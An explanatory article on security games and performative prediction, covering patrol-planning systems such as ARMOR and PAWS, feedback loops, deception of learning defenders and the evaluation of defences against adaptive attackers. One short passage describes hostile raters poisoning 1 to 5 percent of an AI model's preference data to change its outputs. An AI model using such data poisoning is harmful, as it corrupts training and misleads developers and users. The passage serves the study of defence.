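# Evaluating AI systems whose deployment changes the adversary they predict

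## What is a security game, and how does deployment change the attacker?

Some AI systems predict where an adversary will strike and send defenders there. Police at Los Angeles airport have used one to decide where to put checkpoints, the US Coast Guard to plan boat patrols, and wildlife rangers to choose where to look for snares. Adversaries can change their behaviour in response to the defence. A smuggler who keeps seeing police on one road can take another, wait until there are fewer police, or give up.

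Suppose a police force counts past incidents at each location and sends most of its patrols where the counts are highest. In *IRIS*, a paper on a scheduling tool for US air marshals, Tsai, Rathi and colleagues describe how an intelligent attacker watches the new patrols and starts to strike the locations with little protection, where attacks used to be rare. The counts were correct, but they record how attackers behaved before these patrols began.

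Developers of AI models face a version of this problem with misuse safeguards (the refusals, filters and account checks meant to stop users from getting harmful help). People who want that help can change how they ask for it. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose that AI overseers use security games, as patrol planners have since about 2006.

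### The model

A security game is a model in which a defender spreads limited protection over several targets and an attacker chooses what to attack in response. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) assigns each target four payoffs: one for the defender and one for the attacker if an attack there meets a patrol, and one for each if it does not. The payoffs can take any values, as long as a patrol at the target makes the attack better for the defender and worse for the attacker. Patrols at other targets do not affect either side's payoff from the attack.

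The defender never has enough patrols for every target, and a fixed timetable leaves the same gaps every week. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, point out that an adversary can learn such a timetable and plan an attack around it. The defender therefore chooses a mixed strategy, which sets the probability of each action and leaves the choice to chance. A target's coverage is the probability that it is protected at a given time. If a force with two patrols guards targets 1 and 2 on half its days and targets 2 and 3 on the other half, the coverages are 1/2, 1 and 1/2. When a target with coverage *c* is attacked, each side's average payoff is *c* times its payoff for a covered target plus (1 − *c*) times its payoff for an uncovered one.

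The defender moves first. Patrols go out every day, often in plain sight, and an attacker can watch for weeks before acting. The attacker can then know how likely a patrol is to be in each place, though not where it will be tomorrow. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the best plan for a defender who commits first, assuming the attacker sees the plan and makes the best possible response. The idea comes from economics, where it described a leading firm and a rival that follows.

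Showing an opponent one's plan can be an advantage. In a small game described by Pita and colleagues, the leader earns 2 when both players move at the same time, but 3.5 by openly committing to choose between two actions with a coin toss. The commitment changes the follower's best reply to one that suits the leader better.

Some attackers choose a target without observing the defence, especially when it is hard to see, as with undercover officers. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the Stackelberg plan, which assumes a watchful attacker, is still an equilibrium plan against such an attacker, provided that a patrol able to guard a group of targets can also guard any part of that group. Airport checkpoints meet this condition, but the guarantee fails for air marshals because a marshal who flies out has to fly back.

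### Two targets and one patrol

Suppose target A is worth 6 to the attacker and target B is worth 3. The defender has one patrol, which can cover one target at a time. An attack on a covered target yields 0, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

If the patrol always stands at A, the attacker goes to B and takes 3. If it always stands at B, the attacker goes to A and takes 6. If the patrol chooses by coin toss each day, an attack yields an average of 3 at A and 1.5 at B, so the attacker chooses A and still averages 3.

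To find the best plan, let *c* be the probability that the patrol is at A. An attack on A is worth 6 × (1 − *c*). An attack on B is worth 3 × *c*, since B is open whenever the patrol is at A. While one target is more attractive than the other, the defender can gain by shifting some coverage towards it, so the best plan makes the two equal:

6 − 6*c* = 3*c*, which gives *c* = 2/3.

In the Stackelberg equilibrium, the patrol spends two days in three at A and one in three at B, in random order, and an attack on either target yields 2 on average.

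The coverages here happen to be in proportion to the values of the targets, but proportional coverage is no longer the best plan if we add a target C, worth 1. A defender who weights patrols by value covers A, B and C with 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the attacker can expect 2.4 by attacking A. Keeping the old plan and leaving C uncovered limits the attacker to 2, because C is worth only 1 even when unguarded. Tsai and colleagues also criticize weighting by value for ignoring how the attacker will respond to the weights, though they find it does better than spreading patrols evenly.

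If each attack in the two-target game takes 2.5 in equipment, time or risk, the attacker won't attack under the equilibrium plan, because an attack yields only 2. Under the fixed patrol at A, an attack on B still yields 3, so the attacker will attack B.

| Defender's plan | Attacker's choice when attacks are free | Defender's average loss | Attacker's choice when an attack costs 2.5 | Defender's average loss |
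|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at A | B | 3 | B | 3 |
| Even chance of A or B | A | 3 | A | 3 |
| A with probability 2/3, B with 1/3 | A or B | 2 | No attack | 0 |

The defender with the best plan now has no attack data. The same would be true of any plan that puts the patrol at A between 7/12 and 5/6 of the time (roughly 58 to 83 percent), because both attacks would be unprofitable. Defenders at 60 and 67 percent would therefore have identical, empty logs. Yet if the attacker's cost fell from 2.5 to 2.3, attacks would resume at 60 percent, where attacking A yields 2.4, but not at 67 percent.

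### Planning for the worst case

A defender who doesn't trust any guess about what the attacker wants can use a maximin strategy, the plan with the best worst-case result. In the two-target game with free attacks, covering A with probability 2/3 is both the maximin strategy and the Stackelberg equilibrium, since every other plan leaves some target where the defender would lose more than 2. The two coincide in all zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, because an attacker who seeks the largest gain also inflicts the largest loss.

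The Stackelberg and maximin plans can differ when the attacker and defender value outcomes differently. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets and one patrol. The attacker receives 1 for reaching any uncovered target and 0 otherwise. The defender receives 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target, and 0 for missing. The Stackelberg plan covers each target a third of the time. The maximin plan covers them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which guarantees the defender an expected payoff of 6/11 whichever target the attacker chooses.

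The defender's expected utility under the Stackelberg plan depends on how the attacker breaks a tie. Equal coverage leaves the attacker indifferent between the targets, and the standard definition, the "strong" Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes the attacker chooses the one that is best for the defender. Here that is the third target, which gives the defender an expected utility of 1. If the attacker chose the first target instead, it would be only 1/3, which is less than the maximin plan guarantees.

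Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, a survey of the field, defend the convention by arguing that the defender can usually adjust the coverage slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers the target that suits the defender. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, accept that this works against a perfect attacker but worry about one who makes small mistakes. Close to a tie, a small mistake barely reduces the attacker's payoff but can greatly increase the defender's loss. They proved that for almost all payoffs in leader-follower games, a best plan that relies on real randomisation has this weakness. Zero-sum games are an exception. In the survey's four-target example, the best plan leaves the attacker with an expected gain of exactly zero at every target, while the defender's expected loss works out at 0.5 at one target and about 4.7 at another.

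### Five systems for planning patrols

Most of the practical evidence on security games comes from five systems, which researchers built with the agencies that would use them:

- ARMOR began in August 2007 to choose the times and places of road checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, and soon afterwards the terminals that dog teams patrol.
- IRIS, which the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used since 2009, assigns armed marshals to commercial flights.
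- PROTECT, which An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, describe, schedules Coast Guard boat patrols in ports, starting with Boston in April 2011.
- TRUSTS, the work of Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *TRUSTS*, draws up random ticket inspections for the Los Angeles Metro, whose stations had no gates or turnstiles.
- PAWS predicts where poachers will set snares in wildlife reserves and plans ranger patrols, as Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, explain.

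These systems predict attacks in different ways. ARMOR's developers had almost no attacks to learn from, so they asked airport security experts how much harm a successful attack on each terminal would do, then derived the attacker's behaviour from an equilibrium calculation. PAWS learns from rangers' records of their routes and the snares they find. This difference largely determines what anyone can check afterwards. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) calls the evaluation of the security systems limited and counts TRUSTS as the only infrastructure project with a true field test.

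Their developers also made different assumptions about the attacker. ARMOR and IRIS do not treat the game as zero-sum, because a terrorist group might count the publicity from a failed attack as a success. An and colleagues started PROTECT with a zero-sum game for simplicity, since any other kind requires separate estimates of what the attacker values. But instead of assuming a perfect attacker, they used quantal response, a model in which the attacker is more likely to choose better options but does not always choose the best one. The game in TRUSTS is zero-sum because the money a rider pays is the money the transit system receives.

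### Four forms of adaptation

Adaptation is any change in the adversary's behaviour that the defence causes. It takes four main forms, and a single attacker may show several.

Deterrence means people do not attempt attacks they would otherwise have made. A Metro rider without a ticket risks a fine. Yin and colleagues assume that the rider compares the fare with the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of meeting an inspector. If the fare is 2 dollars and the fine is 200, buying a ticket is cheaper once that chance passes 1 percent. A rider who pays for this reason has responded to the patrols but does not appear in an inspector's notes.

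Displacement means that attacks move to another place, time, method or tool. A bicycle thief who finds a guard at one station's racks may walk to the next station. In the two-target game, the fixed patrol at A displaces attacks to B. The defender still benefits, losing 3 instead of 6, but counting incidents only at A would make the patrol look completely successful.

Learning means that the adversary works out how the defence behaves and uses that knowledge. Yin and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 82 percent of Metro riders travelled at least three days a week, and someone who takes the same train every morning soon has a fair idea of how often inspectors come. Learning takes time, which affects any trial of a new defence. A newcomer who knows nothing about the fixed patrol will probably try A first, since A is worth more, and meet the patrol there. The patrol might therefore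 stop every attack in the opening weeks but none after the attacker has noticed the pattern.

Deception means that the adversary feeds the system false data. A spammer can open accounts with a mail provider and mark the spam as wanted mail, so that the filter learns to let it through. Kim and colleagues describe the equivalent for AI models. Companies pay people to compare a model's answers and then train the model on those judgements, and a hostile rater can submit false ones. Corrupting 1 to 5 percent of this data can be enough to change the model's outputs. An attacker could likewise deceive a patrol planner who follows incident counts by staging low-effort incidents at B to draw the patrol away from A.

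### Accuracy, catches and harm prevented

There are at least three measures of how well one of these systems performs. Accuracy is how often its predictions about attacks come true. Catches are the attacks the defence finds or stops. Harm prevented is the loss that would have occurred without the defence, minus the loss that occurs with it. People often substitute one of these measures for another, but when the adversary adapts, one can rise while another falls.

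In the two-target game, neither prediction accuracy nor the number of catches is a reliable guide to the defender's losses. While the patrol stays at A, an analyst who predicts that every attack will come at B is always right, but the defender still loses 3 per attack. If the defender acts on the prediction and moves the patrol to B, a watchful attacker switches to A and the prediction fails. The even split catches half of all attacks and the fixed patrol catches none, yet the defender loses 3 on average under both. When attacks cost 2.5, the equilibrium plan also catches nobody, because nobody attacks. It prevents a loss of 6, while the fixed patrol, with the same number of catches, prevents a loss of only 3, since the attacker would have taken 6 at A if there were no patrol.

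A more accurate model can do less good, even when there is no adversary. Perrault and colleagues report a case from tuberculosis care in Mumbai, where health workers had to choose which patients to contact about missed medication. The researchers trained one model to predict missed doses as accurately as possible and another to focus on the patients whom a call could help. The second model was less accurate but led to about 15 percent more successful interventions.

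The choice of measure also affects how a system is designed, because a planner has to maximise something. TRUSTS maximises revenue, which includes both ticket sales and fines. If inspections on a route are frequent enough to make everyone buy a ticket, inspectors issue no fines and revenue is as high as it can be, so the objective fully counts deterrence. The patrol planner in PAWS, as Perrault and colleagues describe it, maximises the expected number of snares that rangers find, so its objective does not count poachers who stay away because of the patrols.

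## Why can't such a system be scored on past data?

Developers usually test a predictive model by training it on part of their records and measuring how often it correctly predicts the rest. This held-out accuracy helps detect a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it assumes that future cases will resemble past ones and that using the model will not change them. The second assumption is safe for a model that identifies birds in photographs, because the birds look the same whether or not anyone uses it. It fails for a model that directs patrols, because attackers respond to where the patrols go.

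### The retraining cycle

In the two-target game with free attacks, A is worth 6 to the attacker and B is worth 3. Before there was a patrol, the attacker always chose A. A model trained on half of the records of these attacks predicts A every time and is right about every attack in the other half. The defender therefore puts the patrol at A. The attacker sees it and switches to B, so the model is now wrong about every attack.

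Retraining after each attack, using only the latest one, would increase the defender's losses in this example. After the attack at B, the patrol moves to B, so the attacker returns to A and takes 6. The patrol then moves back to A, and the attacker takes 3 at B. Losses alternate between 6 and 3, averaging 4.5, compared with 3 if the patrol never leaves A and 2 under the equilibrium plan.

A longer record doesn't help much. After many rounds, the defender has a log in which half the attacks were at A and half at B, and an analyst might replay it to estimate how much other plans would have lost.

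| Defender's plan | Average loss when replayed on the log | Average loss in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always at A | 1.5 | 3 |
| Always at B | 3 | 6 |
| Even chance of A or B | 2.25 | 3 |
| A with probability 2/3, B with 1/3 | 2 | 2 |

The replay favours the fixed patrol at A, because it assumes that the attacker would have kept attacking A and failing. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong and colleagues, 2017) avoids this mistake by using "Stackelberg regret", which compares a learner's losses with those of the best fixed rule, given the responses that rule would have provoked. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) proves that this measure can conflict with the replay. In the worst case, a learner that does almost as well as the best rule in the replay does much worse than the best rule once responses are counted, and the reverse can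 also happen.

### Two earlier statements of the problem

Economists argued about this in the 1970s, when governments wanted to use forecasters' large statistical models of the economy to compare policies as well. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas accepted that the models forecast well but argued that their success was no evidence about the effects of a new policy. Their equations summarised decisions people had made under existing policy, and people decide differently when policy changes. For example, how much of a pay rise a household spends depends on how long it expects the rise to last. If a new policy makes changes in income more lasting, the old spending equation will be wrong, even if it used to forecast well.

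Lucas also attributed the good forecasts to forecasters refitting their equations to recent data, which worked in the short run because people usually adapt slowly. Similarly, if poachers take months to change their habits, a model retrained every week may predict next week's snares well without being able to predict what would happen under a different patrol plan.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat this as a machine learning problem and begin with school admissions. Studies have found that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school that selects pupils on this basis gives parents a reason to buy books, which they can do cheaply and without anyone reading them.

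"Strategic Classification" models the problem as a Stackelberg game. A "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting people, and a "Contestant" then pays to change their features if acceptance is worth the cost. Suppose that pupils from homes with more than 100 books have done well, and that a school place is worth the price of 40 books to a family. If the school sets the cutoff at 100, any family with more than 60 books will buy enough to pass. If it sets the cutoff at 140, only families that start with more than 100 will pass. On the old records the higher cutoff looks inaccurate, because it rejects good pupils with between 100 and 140 books. It becomes accurate only after families respond, and it makes some of them buy books they don't need.

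Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned a number to how much changing each of 15 features would hurt a spammer. Removing a web link loses a spammer business, for instance, while writing a longer message takes very little effort. Their classifier beat a standard one when spammers altered their messages even slightly, including when the researchers gave it the wrong numbers. But the researchers calculated the spammers' changes from a formula, so the experiment didn't test whether real spammers would react the same way.

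### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that change the data on which people will later judge them. Strategic classification is a special case. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out, nobody has to be manipulating anything: drivers who follow a recommended route can make it slow. The theory judges a model by its performative risk:

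PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* ~ D(*θ*).

Here *θ* stands for the model's settings, *Z* for a single record, and ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) for the model's loss on that record. D(*θ*) is the distribution of records that appear once the model is in use, and E means the average over them. The usual test instead averages the loss over old records, which come from D(*θ*₀), where *θ*₀ is whatever was in place at the time.

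In the two-target game, *θ* can be the coverage of A, written *c*, and the loss can be the value the attacker takes. The attacker chooses the better target, so PR(*c*) is the larger of 6(1 − *c*) and 3*c*. It is lowest at *c* = 2/3, which is again the Stackelberg equilibrium. Perdomo and colleagues show that in strategic classification the model with the lowest performative risk is always the Stackelberg equilibrium.

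They call that model performatively optimal. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that appear while it is in use, so that retraining on those data gives the same model. A stable model may not be optimal. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening when the forecast is 50 percent, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 75 percent is stable, because the event then happens 75 percent of the time. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83 percent. The event then happens only 77 percent of the time, but the higher forecast has made it more likely and therefore easier to predict. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

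An optimal plan may also be unstable. When the patrol covers A with probability 2/3, the attacker in the two-target game is indifferent between the targets. If the next few attacks all happen to be on A, a defender who retrains on them will move the patrol there full time and restart the cycle.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

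The sensitivity *ε* is the most the distribution of records can move when the settings change by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other. The smoothness *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the records or settings change. The strong convexity *γ* is the least curvature the loss can have. A sharply curved loss has a well-defined lowest point, so a small shift in the data moves the best settings only slightly.

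Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, a ratio that later papers call *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. If *ρ* is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

The two-target game fails this condition in two ways. The attacker switches from A to B as soon as coverage of A passes 2/3, so a tiny change in the plan can move every attack, and no finite *ε* describes the response. The loss on each record is also linear in *c*, so *γ* is zero.

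### Strong and abrupt responses

Sudden jumps are common outside security too. Public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In Wisconsin, the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff, according to research cited as an example in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026).

Better algorithms help only to a point. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that retraining on data from several past versions of a model converges in more cases than retraining on the latest data alone. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once *ρ* is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium,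 a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Researchers know of no efficient way to find one in general. In strategic classification, even finding a rule that no change to a single label would improve is hard.

Farina and Perdomo get around this by letting the developer choose at random among several models. They use a "no-regret" algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice on the same data. A random draw from the models it produces is stable, however people respond. In the two-target game, such an algorithm shifts a little coverage toward the attacked target after each attack, instead of moving the whole patrol. If the shifts get smaller over time, coverage of A settles near 2/3 and the average loss near 2.

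That good result depends on the game. No-regret algorithms meet the replay standard, but Chen and colleagues showed that meeting it can conflict with doing well once the adversary's responses are taken into account. A stable mixture of models may therefore still be a poor defence.

The attacker's gain also depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose the defender chooses the patrol's location at random each day, picking A with probability 2/3 and B otherwise. An attacker who knows only these odds gains 2 on average. An attacker who sees where the patrol is before choosing a target gains 3 when it is at A and 6 when it is at B, an average of 4. Farina and Perdomo assume the second case, in which people respond to the model actually drawn.

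All these methods learn by deploying one model after another. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reduces the number of deployments to roughly *d* log(1/*τ*), where *d* is the number of adjustable settings and *τ* is the error the developer will accept. It also proves that when *τ* is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. The paper's example is a social media platform that might release a few dozen models a year, but a security agency would have to wait for real attacks under each new plan.

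### Records that follow the patrols

Unlike the defender's log described so far, which included every attack, real logs mostly contain offences that someone noticed. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied drug crime in Oakland, California, where police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. But using a national health survey and a simulated population of the city, they estimated that rates of drug use were fairly similar across Oakland.

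They then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor of crime-prediction software, on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have sent officers back to the areas that already dominated the records, and would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if officers found more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. They added 20 percent to the crimes observed in each targeted place and fed the results back into the algorithm. Its predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already chosen. Held-out accuracy would not reveal this error, because the test records come from the same patrols, so a bad predictor can appear to succeed. This differs from the problem of an adaptive attacker, who can make a good predictor fail after deployment.

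The 20 percent was an assumption, and The Markup (2021) noted that the study did not involve predictions that police had used. A PredPol representative told Mic that the company does not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. PredPol's founders later reported that in Los Angeles the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This similarity is weak evidence against a feedback loop, since analysts often work from the same police records.

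The feedback loop can arise even when officers are unbiased. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the log starts with 11 offences in the first and 10 in the second. If the patrol always goes to the district with more logged offences, and records only what it sees, it will never visit the second. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves why this happens in a mathematical model. Reports from the public weaken the loop but cannot remove it on their own. The paper removes it by changing the data that go into the system, which then learns the true crime rates. Poaching records have a similar gap, because rangers find snares only where they walk and miss some even there.

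### Attackers who mislead a learning defender

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan et al., 2019) studies a form of deception in which the attacker imitates someone with different aims. Suppose the defender in the two-target game knows its own losses, 6 at A and 3 at B, but has to infer what the attacker wants. The attacker behaves like someone who values B at 6 and A at 3. If the defender believes this, it will send the patrol to B two days in three and expect attacks to continue there, with an average loss of 1. The attacker then strikes A and averages 4, twice as much as under the equilibrium plan.

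Held-out accuracy would not expose the deception, because a model trained on the false behaviour will predict the next attack correctly as long as the attacker keeps it up. If the defender splits the patrol evenly while learning, the deceptive attacker has to accept a payoff of 1.5 at B instead of 3 at A. That may be worthwhile for a poacher who plans to return for years, but someone planning a single attack has no chance to make up the loss.

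In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019), the defender commits in advance to a policy for using what it learns, designed with manipulation in mind. This significantly improved the defender's results in randomly generated games. In the two-target game, the defender can use a simpler maximin plan, which limits the average loss to 2 whatever the attacker pretends to want.

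### What past data can still establish

Past records are still useful for learning about things a new defence doesn't change, which may include what each target is worth to an attacker and how much money or effort it takes to switch methods. Economists responded to Lucas similarly, by trying to estimate the aims and constraints behind people's decisions.

The attacker's values are easier to learn if the defender has used several plans. In the two-target game, an attacker who faces 60 percent coverage of A will attack A, because the average payoff is 2.4 there and 1.8 at B. At 70 percent coverage, the attacker will choose B, where the average payoff is 2.1, compared with 1.8 at A. A defender who didn't know the values could infer from these two choices that A is worth between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much as B. If the patrol had never left A, the log would contain only attacks on B, and the defender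 couldn't use it to estimate the ratio.

*Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem* (2019) cites a proof that three defender strategies are enough to learn one widely used model type for imperfect attackers, and notes that another method's accuracy depends heavily on which strategies the defender has tried. Developers can therefore make held-out tests more informative by training a model of the attacker's responses on records from some patrol plans and scoring it on records from others. The test still assumes that the attackers had finished adapting to each plan and were not faking their behavior to mislead the defender.

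Repeated deployments can also reveal how strongly a model affects its own data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that an outcome is the sum of a part that does not depend on the model and a part proportional to the model's prediction. Under that assumption, two rounds of retraining are enough to separate the two parts.

Suppose a site would have 18 attacks a month without patrols, and the defender sends patrols in proportion to the forecast, preventing half an attack for each attack forecast. A forecast of 20 leads to 8 attacks. The retrained model then forecasts 8, which leads to 14 attacks. Lowering the forecast by 12 raised the number of attacks by 6, so the feedback is −0.5. The defender can now add half of 20 to the 8 observed attacks to recover the original 18, and calculate the stable forecast of 12, which would lead to 12 attacks, without further retraining.

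The calculation works only if the underlying number of attacks and the strength of the response stay the same throughout. Hardt shows that the ratio of successive changes no longer isolates the model's effect if attackers are still learning or the poaching season has begun.

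## How were the airport and Coast Guard systems judged when attacks almost never happened?

Researchers can only measure how attackers respond to a defence if there are attacks to observe. Rangers at Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda remove more than a thousand snares a year, according to Perrault and colleagues. But ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT, which schedule police at Los Angeles airport, air marshals and Coast Guard boats respectively, guard against terrorist attacks. Most airports and ports never experience one, so the systems' developers had to look for other evidence.

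### How many attacks a test needs

Suppose a site can expect one attack every 20 years, and a new patrol schedule halves that rate. To demonstrate the improvement by counting attacks, an analyst has to show that the count is too low to be luck. If attacks are independent and the rate is constant, the count follows a Poisson distribution. When the average count is *μ*, the probability of exactly *k* attacks is

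P(*k*) = *μ*ᵏ exp(−*μ*) / *k*!

where exp is the exponential function and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*.

If the analyst has 400 site-years of records, for example from 40 sites over 10 years, the old rate would produce 20 attacks on average. The probability of 12 or fewer would be 3.9 percent, and of 13 or fewer, 6.6 percent. An analyst who accepts a 5 percent risk of crediting a useless schedule would therefore credit the schedule only if there were 12 or fewer attacks. If the schedule has halved the rate, the average is 10 attacks and the chance of seeing 12 or fewer is 79 percent. This chance of detecting a real effect is the test's power, and researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. With fewer records, the analyst would probably miss the improvement or have little better than an even chance of detecting it.

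| Site-years of records | Average attacks at the old rate | Most attacks that would count as an improvement | Chance of detecting a halved rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 29% |
| 200 | 10 | 4 | 44% |
| 300 | 15 | 8 | 66% |
| 400 | 20 | 12 | 79% |

Even 400 site-years is optimistic, because it assumes the analyst already knows the old attack rate. Estimating that rate from similar sites without the schedule would require roughly 800 site-years with the schedule and 800 without it. Terrorist attacks also may not be independent. One group can strike several places in a week, and a group that avoids a protected site may attack a comparison site instead, which would exaggerate the schedule's benefit.

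A single airport provides very little information about whether a schedule prevents attacks. Ten years without an attack would have a probability of 61 percent if the schedule did nothing and 78 percent if it halved the rate. Even if the schedule stopped every attack, the analyst would need 60 years without one to rule out luck at the 5 percent level.

Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) contrast airport security with fraud detection in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*. Companies see far more fraud than airports see terrorism, and they can often work out afterwards which cases their software missed. They can also try several methods on the same live data, while an airport may have to run one schedule at a time. An airport could switch its system on and off on different days to compare the results, but the paper calls this "at best impractical and at worst unethical".

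### What ARMOR changed at Los Angeles airport

The airport serves 70 to 80 million passengers a year and has eight terminals. ARMOR scheduled its road checkpoints and dog teams by solving a game with several types of attacker, then drawing schedules at random from the best plan.

Before ARMOR, the police staffed one checkpoint a day and left it in place all day. They rotated through the possible locations in a fixed order, so anyone who had noted the order could predict the next location. Under ARMOR, checkpoints moved during the day. The police also began to run more than one, because their security budget had grown. Any comparison of the airport before and after 2007 therefore mixes the effects of the software and the extra checkpoints.

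### Three dog teams against six

Taylor and colleagues, who include some of ARMOR's developers, collected the evidence on the system. They used the game model to calculate the defender's expected payoff on seven days and found that three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR did better than six placed uniformly at random.

The researchers used the same payoffs to build the schedule and to score it. With equal numbers of teams, ARMOR couldn't lose this comparison, because it searches for the plan with the highest score. It could win with half as many teams only if some terminals were much more valuable than others, and those values came from experts' estimates.

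Whether three well-placed dog teams protect better than six randomly placed ones can depend on those estimates. Suppose one terminal is worth 10 to an attacker, the other seven are worth 1 each, and an attack yields nothing if a dog team is there. Six teams placed at random in different terminals cover each terminal 75 percent of the time, so the attacker can gain 2.5 on average by attacking the valuable one. With three teams, the best plan covers the valuable terminal 93 percent of the time and each of the others about 30 percent, which limits the attacker's average gain to 0.7. But if the experts were wrong and every terminal is worth 1, the attacker can still gain 0.7 on average against the three teams and only 0.25 against the six.

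Taylor and colleagues varied some of the model's inputs. They changed the proportions of two types of attacker from 0 to 100 percent, and ARMOR beat random placement at every proportion, with one, two or three checkpoints. They also multiplied all the defender's losses from successful attacks by four. The plans for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and the plan for two changed only slightly.

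The second test is mild because multiplying every loss by four keeps the targets in the same order of value and doesn't change what the attacker wants. A harder test would change that order, as in the example above. The paper acknowledges that arbitrary changes to the payoffs can produce arbitrary changes in the best schedule.

Taylor and colleagues also tested the usual assumption that an attacker choosing between equally attractive targets picks the one best for the defender. They recalculated the results for an attacker who chooses at random among the tied targets, and for one who chooses the worst for the defender. The defender's average payoff over 161 trials barely changed. This suggests that the assumption did not make the system look much better than it was, although the test still relies on the experts' payoffs.

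### The pirates and treasure game

The model also assumes that attackers make good choices and know the odds of meeting a patrol. To see how people behave, the researchers ran a laboratory game called "pirates and treasure", which represented an attack on an airport terminal. Players learned what they could win or lose with each choice and, in some versions, how the pirates divided their time among the places where they kept gold. The players then chose where to strike, and their pay depended on how well they did.

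The researchers varied the payoffs and how much players could observe, from nothing to the exact odds. ARMOR's plans beat uniform random placement in every condition, often by a large margin. This is better evidence than the model alone, because the players were free to behave differently from the model's attacker. Newer plans designed to exploit players' mistakes did better than ARMOR's against some opponents, which shows that some players did behave differently.

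The experiment tested how people choose when the researchers set the stakes, so it couldn't show whether the airport experts had judged terrorists' aims correctly. Paid volunteers may also differ from people planning an attack. And uniform random placement is easy to beat when targets differ in value, because it protects the least important targets as much as the most important ones.

### Guns at the checkpoints

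Evidence from the airport itself was scarcer. Taylor and colleagues list seven stops in January 2009 at which police found a total of 29 guns, 22 of them at one stop on January 9. Three stops led to no arrest, and the other four led to five arrests. The researchers call the data encouraging, though not conclusive, and add that potential attackers appear to be "caught at a high rate".

The paper doesn't give the number of vehicles searched or the hours that checkpoints were open, so readers can't calculate a rate of finds. Judging whether ARMOR improved that rate would also require the same figures for a period before it was used. If the police went from one checkpoint to three, finds could triple even if the schedule were no better. The list also doesn't show that anyone with a gun was planning to attack the airport.

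Even a reliable increase in finds would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the police were catching a larger share of the people carrying weapons or that more people were carrying them. If the checkpoints persuaded people to leave their guns at home, finds would fall and the checkpoints would seem to be failing.

Taylor and colleagues suggest comparing checkpoint detentions with detentions made by other security methods at the airport. If checkpoint detentions rose after ARMOR was introduced while the others stayed flat or fell, the new checkpoint schedule would be a more likely cause than a general increase in crime. The airport treated those figures as sensitive and did not release them to researchers. Perrault and colleagues later reported that, according to the police, seizures of guns and drugs rose significantly after ARMOR was introduced, but the extra checkpoints could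 also have caused that increase.

### What the experts thought

Senior police officers praised ARMOR. Erroll Southers, an assistant chief of the airport police, told a Congressional hearing that the airport was safer than 18 months earlier, partly because of the system. Israeli transport security specialists who reviewed the airport called ARMOR a key part of the airport's defences. Officers could override its schedules but had chosen not to, which Taylor and colleagues take as a sign of confidence.

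Experts can spot an obvious gap, such as a road that never has a checkpoint, and can assess measures that the public doesn't see. But they were no better able than the researchers to observe how many attacks ARMOR had prevented. Officers who accept every schedule may trust the software or just find it convenient. Taylor and colleagues say that expert studies are not very useful for measuring ARMOR's benefit, although the system would be hard to deploy without experts' support.

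### Which tests are accurate?

The paper also sets out ten possible tests, with ratings for accuracy and cost.

| Test | Type | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Mathematical | High | Low |
| Attacker's resources against payoff | Mathematical | High | Low |
| Defence spending against damage | Mathematical | High | Low |
| Simulated attacks | Simulation | High | Low |
| Human studies | Laboratory | Medium | Medium |
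| Foiled attacks | Natural experiment | Low | Low |
| Red team | Test at the real site | Low | High |
| Expert evaluation | Qualitative | Low | Medium |
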